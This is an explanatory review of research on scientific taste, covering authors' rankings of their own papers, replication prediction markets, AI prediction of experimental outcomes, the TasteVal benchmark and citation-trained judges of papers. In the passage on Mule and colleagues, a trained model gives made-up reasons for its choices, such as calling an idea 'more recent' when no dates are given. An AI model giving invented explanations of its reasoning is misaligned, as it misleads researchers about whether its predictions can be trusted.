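Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, tried this at ICML, another major machine learning conference. Just after the 2023 submission deadline, they asked all authors with more than one submission to rank their own submissions by quality, and 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers. Su and colleagues found reliable citation records for 1,527 of these papers, by 797 authors, and counted their citations over 16 months from July 2023.

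The papers that authors ranked first received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked last. To compare this with peer review, Su and colleagues also took each author's submissions with the highest and lowest review scores.

| Average citations | Accepted: top | Accepted: bottom | Rejected: top | Rejected: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the author's own ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
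| By final review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| By first review score | 23.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 |

Only the gaps for authors' rankings were statistically significant. For accepted papers, much of the lead that authors' rankings have over review scores comes from a single paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, while reviewers scored it below the same authors' other submissions. If it counts once in the averages, removing it shrinks the gap for authors' rankings from 13.5 to about 10 citations and widens the gap for final review scores from 7.9 to about 11. The purpose of picking winners is to find papers like this one, so it shouldn't be ignored, but one paper can't show that authors are generally better at finding them.

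The evidence is stronger for rejected papers, where authors' favourites had about six more citations than their last choices, while the final review scores made a difference of less than one citation. Su and colleagues suggest that reviewers may take less care over the exact score once they have decided to reject a paper.

Authors' favourites also include most of the big successes. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were the first choice of at least one of their authors, while 14 had the highest initial review score among an author's submissions. But up to 52% of all the papers could be somebody's first choice, since 797 authors can have at most 797 favourites. The ranking makes little difference for ordinary papers, as the median accepted favourite had 8 citations and the median last choice had 6.

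Authors could know things that reviewers don't, such as which result surprised them, which experiments failed, and whether a method works on problems the paper doesn't mention. They may also know things that have little to do with quality, such as which paper colleagues are already excited about. More than a quarter of the submissions were online before the deadline. Low-ranked papers were also more likely to have been rejected by an earlier conference, so some authors had already seen other reviewers' opinions.

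Authors can also make their rankings come true by promoting their favourite and building on it. Su and colleagues checked some of these explanations. Favourites went online only four days earlier on average, and the result held when the researchers excluded self-citations. They could not rule out that authors gave more talks about their favourites or put more effort into the accompanying software.

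Even people who know a paper equally well often disagree about it. In the NeurIPS survey, co-authors who ranked the same papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time. By the formula for pairwise accuracy, that rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between their opinions, compared with about 0.3 for reviewers.

### Expert judgment as a training label

Review scores are appealing as training labels, the answers an AI model learns to reproduce, because they are plentiful and available years before citations. But *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* notes that low agreement between reviewers limits how closely any outside system can match their scores.

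The NeurIPS figures give a rough estimate of that limit. If two committees' average scores correlate at 0.59, they will agree about 70% of the time on which of two random papers is better. A judge who knew exactly what reviewers would think on average would agree with either committee about 78% of the time. A model trained on thousands of reviews could fall between these figures, and so predict the field's opinion better than a single committee does, because individual reviewers' quirks would partly cancel out. A score well above 78% on random pairs would be reason to suspect that the model had access to the scores it was meant to predict.

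Reviewers agree fairly well about weak work, and work they score low tends to get fewer citations, so a model trained on their judgments could probably learn to screen out poor proposals. It would learn much less about which good proposals will be exceptional. Labels such as "chosen for a talk" are especially poor for this, since a second committee would usually have chosen different papers.

More reviews would reduce random noise but not mistakes that reviewers share. If most reviewers undervalue novel proposals, the average scores for those proposals will be too low, and a model trained on them will learn to undervalue novelty too. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it is better for them to make different ones, so that no type of paper is always rejected. If one committee misjudges a paper, its author can submit it to another. But if every conference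 or funder used the same model, it would make the same mistake each time.

Authors' rankings of their own papers could be a useful second label, since they take little effort to collect and contain information that review scores lack. But they can't be used to compare papers by different authors, and participants in the 2023 study had nothing to gain by lying. Su and colleagues report that ICML planned to use rankings in its decisions from 2026, which gives authors a reason to rank strategically. The participants had also finished the work before they ranked it, whereas a system that chooses research directions has to compare projects before anyone has seen a result. The nearest human labels for that task are grant scores, which have the weakest record of prediction and no outcomes for the projects that funders turned down.

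## Predicting and designing experiments: people and models

People who predict an experiment's result usually learn whether they were right, often within weeks, while reviewers rarely learn whether their scores were right. Researchers can therefore test this part of research taste by collecting predictions in advance and checking them against a definite result.

### Betting on replications

The longest record of such forecasts comes from replications, in which researchers repeat a published experiment to see whether its result holds. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran betting markets on 44 psychology studies that a large project was about to replicate. Each participant received $100 to trade contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated and nothing if it didn't. A price of 70 cents roughly means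 that traders gave the study a 70% chance of replicating.

Of the 41 replications finished in time, 16 succeeded. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets predicted 29 outcomes correctly (71%). However, predicting that every study would fail would have been right 25 times (61%), and a lead of four studies could easily be luck. In a survey before trading began, the participants' average estimate was right only 58% of the time. Giving more weight to people who claimed expertise in a study's subject lowered this to 50%.

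The markets did better on replications of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, where traders correctly predicted 18 of the outcomes. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues repeated the experiments with much larger samples in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018). Eight failed to replicate, and the effects were about half as large as in the original papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018).

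*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined these two projects with two others. The fourth column below shows the base rate, which is the share of answers a forecaster would get right by always giving the more common one.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Always the more common answer | Survey average right | Market right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 38% | 63% | 58% | 70% |
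| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 54% | 67% | 75% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer and colleagues) | 21 | 62% | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 51% | 66% | 73% |

Across all 103 findings, market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes. If the prices of successes and failures each follow a bell curve, then about 84% of the time a finding that replicated would have had a higher price than one that failed. This is much better than reviewers do at predicting citations, but the task is easier. The traders could read the original paper, including its statistics, and Gordon and colleagues found that the strength of the original statistical evidence was related to whether a finding replicated. Some of the traders' skill may therefore have been in spotting weak statistics, which is less useful for judging an idea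 that nobody has tried.

Traders were also too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but only 49% did. Most of the benefit seems to have come from combining many people's opinions rather than from betting, since the plain survey average had a correlation of 0.56 with the outcomes.

Forecasts like these can help decide which experiments to run. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published experiments would replicate, and used the market to choose which ones to repeat.

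### Which experts to ask

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how hard people would work at a task under 15 payments and psychological incentives. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of individual forecasts.

Experts' citations, academic rank, field and experience with the setting did not correlate with the accuracy of their forecasts. Forecasters' effort, confidence and previously demonstrated ability predicted accuracy better. So someone choosing a forecaster should probably look at candidates' past forecasts before their CVs.

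As a group, experts predicted the size of the effects better than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the 15 treatments. The ranking often matters more for choosing experiments, because a forecaster who overestimates every result by 20% still picks the best one.

### When ideas meet experiments

Forecasting is harder when the idea is new, because there is no earlier result to go on. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well expert ratings of new ideas hold up once the ideas are carried out. In a 2024 study by the same team, expert reviewers had rated ideas written by an AI model as more novel than those written by researchers. In the later study, 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones, assigned at random within their preferred topics.

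The researchers spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about each project. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas: on paper | Human ideas: carried out | AI ideas: on paper | AI ideas: carried out |
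|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

On paper, the AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four measures. Once carried out, they scored lower on all four, though with so few projects this difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more is stronger, because it compares each idea's scores before and after it was carried out. For most measures, an idea's score on paper correlated only weakly with its score afterwards.

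The reviewers' comments suggest a reason. Many of them assumed when reading a proposal that the method would work, and asked how interesting it would then be. In the finished paper they could see that it barely beat a simple alternative, or that the experiment lacked a proper comparison. Six AI ideas had also called for large evaluations by people, an attractive feature that the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

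These results are out of date as a measure of AI ability, since the ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The ideas also covered only new ways of prompting language models. But the results are still a good reason to distrust any comparison that rates human and AI proposals without testing them, because the ranking can reverse once someone carries out the projects.

Agents can now do much of that work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that turns a model's ideas into code, runs the code, and feeds the results back to the model. In one of its two test settings, training language models from scratch, more than 90% of the ideas from the two best models ran successfully.

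*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, raised the average score of the model's ideas but not the highest score. Suppose four ideas score 1, 1, 1 and 9 before training and 4, 4, 4 and 9 after it. The average rises from 3 to 5.25, but a laboratory that uses only its best idea gains nothing. Similarly, peer reviewers recognise poor work more reliably than exceptional work.

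### Predicting which idea will win

A model that could predict results would save researchers from having to test every idea. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model pairs of methods that had been compared in the same conference paper, without the results. The model had to predict which method did better on more benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare methods. For example, it might be given two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules and have to predict which one succeeds more often.

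Their system combined a search tool for earlier papers with GPT-4.1, which they trained on 6,000 past pairs. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 test pairs. Each test pair contained at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model could not have memorized the answer. Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%.

That second figure looks like guesswork, but the scoring was stricter than usual. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed, and counted the answer as wrong if the model changed its mind. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, not 50%. In general,

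ordinary pairwise accuracy = strict accuracy + (share of inconsistent pairs)/2,

because a model that changes its answer is right in exactly one of the two orders. If GPT-4.1 was inconsistent on 20% of the pairs, its ordinary accuracy was about 62%. Off-the-shelf models may therefore have had some skill that the strict score hides.

To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists in language research and had five of them judge each of 45 difficult pairs. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs and the system on 64.4%. The gap is only seven pairs, so it is weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages. The experts also spent an average of just nine minutes on each judgment.

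Still, the results don't suggest that the experts had much skill on these pairs. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but each expert's own vote helps decide that majority, so even five people tossing coins would agree with theirs about 69% of the time. Taking only the best expert for each topic raises accuracy to 60%, but the best of five people tossing coins on nine pairs would typically get 69%.

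The most demanding test used unpublished ideas from the study by Si and colleagues. Each idea was compared with an existing method, and the system picked the winner in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least this well about 8% of the time. Interpreting the score also requires knowing how often the existing methods won. If they won 21 times, always picking the existing method would have matched the system's score.

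The researchers tested whether the system relied on superficial clues. Adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas did not mislead it, and it was about as accurate when the older idea won as when the newer one did. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas. Across the 289 that could be tested, accuracy averaged 81% when the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% when it pointed to the wrong one. The system seems to use such clues to some extent without depending on them.

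### Smaller models and unfamiliar fields

Training on past results can also make a small model competitive. For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single chip, scored 77.1% under the same strict scoring. GPT-5, a far larger model from 2025 without this training, scored 61.1%.

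The test was retrospective, and the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the model could learn from papers that appeared after the ones it judged. It was most accurate when one idea had beaten the other by a wide margin, choosing correctly at least 85% of the time, compared with 71% for the closest pairs.

The trained models' advantage disappeared outside the familiar field. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the best trained version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. The trained models gave consistent answers for more than 85% of pairs on the original test. If they were equally consistent on these 705 pairs, the best version's ordinary accuracy was at most about 57%. The best version reached 67% on the pairs that Wen and colleagues assembled, well below the 77% their own system reached.

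Mule and colleagues also trained versions to explain their choices, hoping to make them easier to check. One version increasingly gave empty reasons, such as preferring an idea because it was "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Even when a prediction is correct, a made-up reason does little to help a researcher decide whether to trust the next one.

### How TasteVal works

Picking the better of two ideas is a single decision, while a research project involves a long series of them, each informed by earlier results. TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark of experimental taste, measures how well a model makes the whole series of decisions.

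The benchmark divides the work between two agents. The Researcher, which is the model being tested, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but it can't write or run code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment and reports the numbers without offering advice. One monitoring model rejects instructions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another rejects reports that suggest next steps or reveal scores on the hidden test data. Since every Researcher has the same Coder, a model gains no advantage from being a better programmer. Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it did both jobs itself, so the division doesn't seem to hurt performance.

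The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training text, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Each run may use 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall. The Researcher sees its score on one set of data after each experiment, but its final score comes from another set that it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models and recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task. They had the same Coder and budget as the models, but no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The expert baseline was the best human attempt on each task, so a model that matched it did better than a typical expert in the study.

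### How the compute multiplier is calculated

The main result is the compute multiplier, which measures how much computing a model needs compared with the expert. The idea that taste multiplies the value of computing power also appears in *TastyBench*, which argues that a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same chips. For a single run,

compute multiplier = (expert's GPU-hours to reach a score) / (model's GPU-hours to reach it).

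The two rarely finish with equal scores, so the comparison uses the lower final score. The worse performer counts as having needed all 40 hours to reach it.

Suppose a simple starting solution scores 0 and the expert finishes at 1 after 40 hours. If a model reaches 1 after 20 hours and goes on to 1.5, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. The multiplier doesn't count progress made after the model passed the expert. A weaker model might finish at 0.7, which the expert reached after 5 hours. Its multiplier is 5/40, or about 0.13.

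Jaffe and Sherburn then combine the results across runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. Comparing a model directly with the expert works poorly if the model is very weak or very strong, so they first compare each model with a reference of similar age and then convert the result to a multiplier relative to the expert. For example, a model 1.5 times as efficient as a reference that is 1.4 times as efficient as the expert would score 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1.

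A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same chip. It doesn't follow that half as many chips would be enough, because the results of one experiment can't inform another running at the same time.

### What the models achieved

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
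| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, and the interval around that estimate is entirely above 1. The interval is wide because a model's multiplier can vary greatly between tasks and there were only eight tasks. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

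Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before then. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

Both trends can hold because progress on a task slows as the easy improvements run out. An expert might make most of their progress in the first few hours and only small gains in the remaining time. The table below uses made-up figures for such an expert.

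| Model's final score | When the expert reached that score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.5 hours | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 5 hours | 0.13 |
| 0.85 | 10 hours | 0.25 |
| 0.93 | 20 hours | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 40 hours | 1.00 |

A model's multiplier doubles when its final score improves from 0.40 to 0.70, then rises eightfold when the score improves from 0.70 to 1.00. Steady gains in the final score therefore look like an acceleration in the multiplier once models reach the level where experts find further progress slow. The real figures follow a similar pattern, with the multiplier rising about eightfold from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5 while the final score rose by 63%.

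Another check fits this explanation. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run short, removing much of the slow final stretch, the multiplier's doubling time became longer. But the final scores may also have accelerated by an amount their test was too weak to detect.

Which measure matters depends on what limits the research. A laboratory short of computing time benefits from reaching a known standard in less than half the time. If it needs a result beyond what experts would find, the final score is the better measure, and there Opus 5.5 leads by 14%.

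### How the models worked

The transcripts show that working efficiently doesn't always mean reasoning carefully. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

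More thinking seems to help. When the benchmark's designers made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments instead of waiting, it often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what would make it abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the interval runs from a 14% fall to a 118% rise, so there may have been no effect.

Good predictions reduce the computing needed for research because a researcher who already knows a result doesn't have to run the experiment. To test prediction separately, Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier results in the same run. They measured each error relative to how much the scores usually changed between experiments. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed about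 half of the gap between these two figures. Models' predictions have improved slowly and steadily, so better forecasting alone probably doesn't explain the recent jump in efficiency.

The solutions were seldom original. A model sorted 540 of the final submissions by novelty and classified none as having a major component new to the literature. The more efficient runs mostly combined published methods, and a few modified one. A search through about 1,600 experiments from the best runs also found no inventions. The human experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of their submissions combined known methods and 8% modified one, so the tasks may reward good combinations more than new ideas.

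### What TasteVal leaves out

The tasks give the Researcher a precisely defined goal and quick feedback, since scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. In much real research, people first have to work out how to measure progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so the models had to build their own tests. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. No expert attempted these versions, so people's performance might have dropped as much as the models' did. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about applying the 2.3 figure to research without a clear score, which includes much of alignment.

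TasteVal also gives every Researcher its problem, so it doesn't measure problem selection. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling rate into an existing model for forecasting AI progress, they assumed that problem selection improves as fast as experimental taste. The model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, a result they call a naive extrapolation. The date would be later if problem selection improved more slowly.

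### Proofs of famous problems

The AI proofs of 2026 show that models can be inventive on problems people give them. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction.

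In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Whether VP equals VNP had been an open question since the late 1970s. Aaronson describes the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). These proofs and the October one all have versions that the program Lean can check line by line.

Finding a proof of this kind takes something close to experimental taste. The system could try to prove endless intermediate claims, most of which lead nowhere, so it has to recognise which are promising. That models invented nothing in TasteVal is therefore poor evidence that they can't. They have little reason to invent a method for a 40-hour task when many good ones are already published, but they may have to for a problem that has resisted every known method for decades.

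The proofs are much weaker evidence about problem selection, because people had already picked out these problems as important. The Unique Games Conjecture was famous largely because complexity theorists knew what would follow from it long before anyone could prove it. Choosing to work on it in 2026 took no special insight, since someone had already noticed that this statement, among countless others that nobody could prove, would settle so many questions.

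A list of solved problems also leaves out the failed attempts, so it can't show how often a system picks an approach that works. Mathematicians with a proof checker can reject a wrong answer at once, however convincing it looks. Alignment researchers can seldom rely on such a check, and they have no comparable list of problems that everyone agrees are worth solving.

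## Choosing problems: models trained on citations and compared with researchers

No program can check whether a problem was worth solving the way a proof checker can check a solution. To train a model to choose problems, researchers need a large set of past choices and a way to tell which were better. Most judge by a paper's citations or the journal that published it. Both are proxies for importance, so a model trained on them also learns whatever else earns citations or a place in a good journal.

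### A judge trained on citations

For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million published through 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. Without this matching, a model could score well by picking the older paper or the one in the busier field.

The model reads the two titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning, and picks the paper it predicts has more citations. Reinforcement learning gives it a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Tong and colleagues call the trained model Scientific Judge. They use the same strict two-order scoring as Wen and colleagues, so a model that always picks the first paper scores 0%. Training raised the smallest model's score from 5% to 62%, and much of that gain probably came from learning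 to ignore the order in which the papers are shown.

The table shows the results for a larger version with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (Altmetric scores) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

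The 2025 papers appeared after the training period, so the model can't have learned their citation counts from the training pairs. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics, physics and other fields, though by less.

Two further tests checked for simple shortcuts. In one, the two papers in each of 541 pairs were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same quarter and subfield. This removed much of the advantage of a famous author or university. In the other, 245 pairs had closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the model learned more than which professors and broad topics are popular.

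GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model from OpenAI, scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. The trained model led by 11 pairs in 1,000, which is too small a margin to matter, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%). GPT-5.4's training data may have included information about some of these papers. Even so, the result suggests that training on citations makes a small model perform about as well as a large one.

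### How hard the tests were

Tong and colleagues picked pairs of papers with clearly different citation counts, so the judge's 83% accuracy may not hold for pairs drawn at random. On random pairs, 83% would imply a correlation of about 0.86 with citations, far higher than anyone has achieved from a paper's text. The 88.5% score on ICLR pairs suggests that they also had wide gaps, because even a perfect predictor of reviewers' average opinion would be right on only about 78% of random pairs.

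*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of accuracy on ordinary papers. The benchmark covers about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. One of its seven tasks is to predict how many citations a paper receives in its first year, using only information from before it appeared. The last column below converts each correlation to pairwise accuracy, assuming a bell curve.

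| Information used | Correlation with log citations | Implied pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.49 | 66% |
| Citation records of the authors and references | 0.42 | 64% |
| Title, abstract, key references and authors' earlier papers | 0.54 | 68% |
| All of the above | 0.56 | 69% |
| Best method found by an AI agent in 12 hours | 0.57 | 69% |

These methods are simpler than Scientific Judge, so better models could probably beat them. But the best method's typical error was 4.3 citations, and the average test paper received only 5.8. Forecasts of which topics would grow were weaker still. The best explained 17% of the variation in how much each topic's share of papers changed.

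### A test set chosen by its outcome

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, applied citation training to peer review. They first trained a small model on 16,861 machine learning submissions to write reviews and give ratings like a human reviewer. They then used reinforcement learning on accepted papers to push the ratings towards later citations. The target rating is

target = the smaller of 10 and (citations / 5),

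and the reward is

reward = 10 − 1.8 × |rating − target|,

plus 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model rates it at least 7. For example, a paper with 20 citations has a target of 4, so a rating of 6 earns 10 − 3.6, or 6.4.

Rasool and colleagues tested the model on 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. Their main result, a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, covers only the 1,000 most-cited of these papers, and an editor can't know in advance which papers those will be. Across all 2,365, the correlation was 0.612, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 72%. The sample also leaves out more than three quarters of the rejected papers in the dataset, which they did not match to a later publication.

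The reward also uses raw citation counts from December 2025, although the papers date from 2018 onwards. Older papers have had longer to gather citations, so a model that can estimate a paper's age from its subject has an advantage. Age can't fully explain the correlation, which was still 0.67 among 355 papers from 2024 and 2025.

The comparison with people is doubtful. Rasool and colleagues report that human ratings correlated at 0.492 with citations among the top 1,000 papers. But the average human rating was 5.32 for the most-cited tenth of these papers and 5.06 for the least-cited tenth, with the lowest average in the middle. A correlation of 0.49 should produce a much steeper trend, unless the ratings hardly varied.

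### Learning from journal decisions

Citations take years to arrive and depend on things that nobody knew when the work began. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, instead used the standing of the journal that published each article, a kind of record they call an institutional trace. Individual reviewers are unreliable, but Gong and colleagues argue that thousands of their decisions produce a stable ranking of journals that a model can learn from.

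One study sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers. A program then reduced each article to a "research pitch" containing only its question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. Small models trained on a few thousand examples per field had to predict the journal's tier from the pitch. Their accuracy ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing.

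In management research, Gong and colleagues also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 11 leading models from early 2026.

| Judge, management research | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 general models | 31.1% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Experts' majority vote, without ties | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

The comparison favours the model, which was trained on 4,479 pitches labelled with the tiers it had to predict. The experts had no such practice, and they had to guess a journal's standing from a pitch without the methods and results that editors would have used to decide whether to accept the article. The table therefore doesn't show that experts choose worse projects than the model would.

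It also understates how well the general models judge pitches. When Gong and colleagues asked which of two pitches came from a higher tier, the general models they tested were right 74–79% of the time, and a trained version of GPT-4.1 was right 84% of the time. A model can do well on these pairs and still do poorly on the tier test, because the tier test requires a judge to use the whole scale. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier. A judge that could rank every pitch perfectly but put them all in the same tier would score 25%. Much of the benefit of training may therefore come from learning where the boundaries between tiers are.

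The boundaries between tiers change over time. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles from late 2025, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The version trained on older articles predicted the top tier about 50% too often, probably because journals have become harder to get into.

### What the labels contain besides merit

Prestige may contribute a lot to citation counts. In the study by Ajith and colleagues, a program that knew only the citation records of a paper's authors and references predicted citations almost as well as one that read the title and abstract. Some of this reflects merit, since able researchers write better papers, but well-known researchers also have more people waiting to read their work. When a model is trained to predict journal tiers, the label itself is a measure of prestige.

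The effect of popularity is harder to remove. Scientific Judge was trained on citations but could also predict which of two papers would get more attention online. Tong and colleagues see this as evidence that it learned something general about what communities value. It could equally have learned to recognize fashionable subjects and attractive claims, since these would raise citations, review scores and online attention together. Matching the papers by topic helps only partly, because two papers on the same topic can still differ in how many people are able to use them.

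The text can also reveal how the project turned out. Authors write abstracts after the experiments, so a model's assessment of an abstract that includes "our method outperforms all others" partly reflects the result. Gong and colleagues removed the results, but authors often reframe their question once they know the answer, and the pitch keeps that framing.

When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, a small trained model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, while a larger one's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. The small model probably relied on the theoretical framing and the way authors described their contribution. Gong and colleagues argue that surface clues can't reveal the tiers, because untrained models scored near chance. However, an untrained model may score near chance only because it hasn't learned which clues go with which tier.

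### Rewarding a model for ideas the judge likes

A trained judge can also help to train a model that proposes ideas. Tong and colleagues gave their idea generator, Scientific Thinker, a highly cited paper from 2025 and asked for several follow-up ideas. Scientific Judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was

reward = number of wins / (number of ideas − 1).

In a group of five ideas, an idea that beats three of the other four earns a reward of 3/4. This avoids the difficulty of giving each idea an absolute score, but the best of five poor ideas still earns the full reward.

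Three large language models compared the trained generator's ideas with those of its untrained version and chose between them by majority vote. The 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of the time. It won 83% when the starting papers were newer than any in its training set, so it hadn't simply memorised good follow-ups to particular papers.

Much of this gain did not depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues used a language model that had not been trained on citations to judge the ideas and give the rewards, the generator still beat its original version 73% of the time. Training the judge on citations added about eight percentage points. The generator may mostly have learned to write ideas that language models generally rate highly, and language models also did the final grading. It won 54% of the time on average against ideas from three leading models, which also did the grading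 in that comparison.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas. When researchers carried out the ideas that Si and colleagues tested, the AI-written ones lost their lead over the human ones. Choosing the starting papers was also part of choosing the problem, because someone who builds on a highly cited paper has already settled on a subject that many people care about.

### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

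A different approach is to let a model choose freely and compare its choices with researchers'. An early attempt, *TastyBench* (2025), tested whether models could predict, before any experiments were run, whether an approach would yield insights or improvements. It measured success by citation velocity, how quickly a paper gathers citations, so it had many of the weaknesses described above.

*IdeaTaste* instead compares AI-written proposals with a whole community's later work. The researchers collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. AI agents searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers the same communities published between January and August 2026.

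They compared reading lists by the share of references in common. If a proposal cites 20 papers, a human paper cites 30, and 10 appear on both lists, the overlap is 10/40, or 25%. For ideas, a language model compared five elements: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Rarer matches count for more. The weight of an element is

weight = −log₂(share of human papers that match another human paper on it).

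If one in four papers shares its problem with another paper, the problem has a weight of 2. If one in 32 shares its plan, the plan has a weight of 5.

On average, the agents reached 26% of the human level for references and 18% for ideas. The human level is the score the 2026 papers get when compared with one another, and it is also low. Human papers on machine learning systems, for example, matched one another on only 13.6% of the weighted elements. So the 18% doesn't mean that 18% of the proposals matched a real paper.

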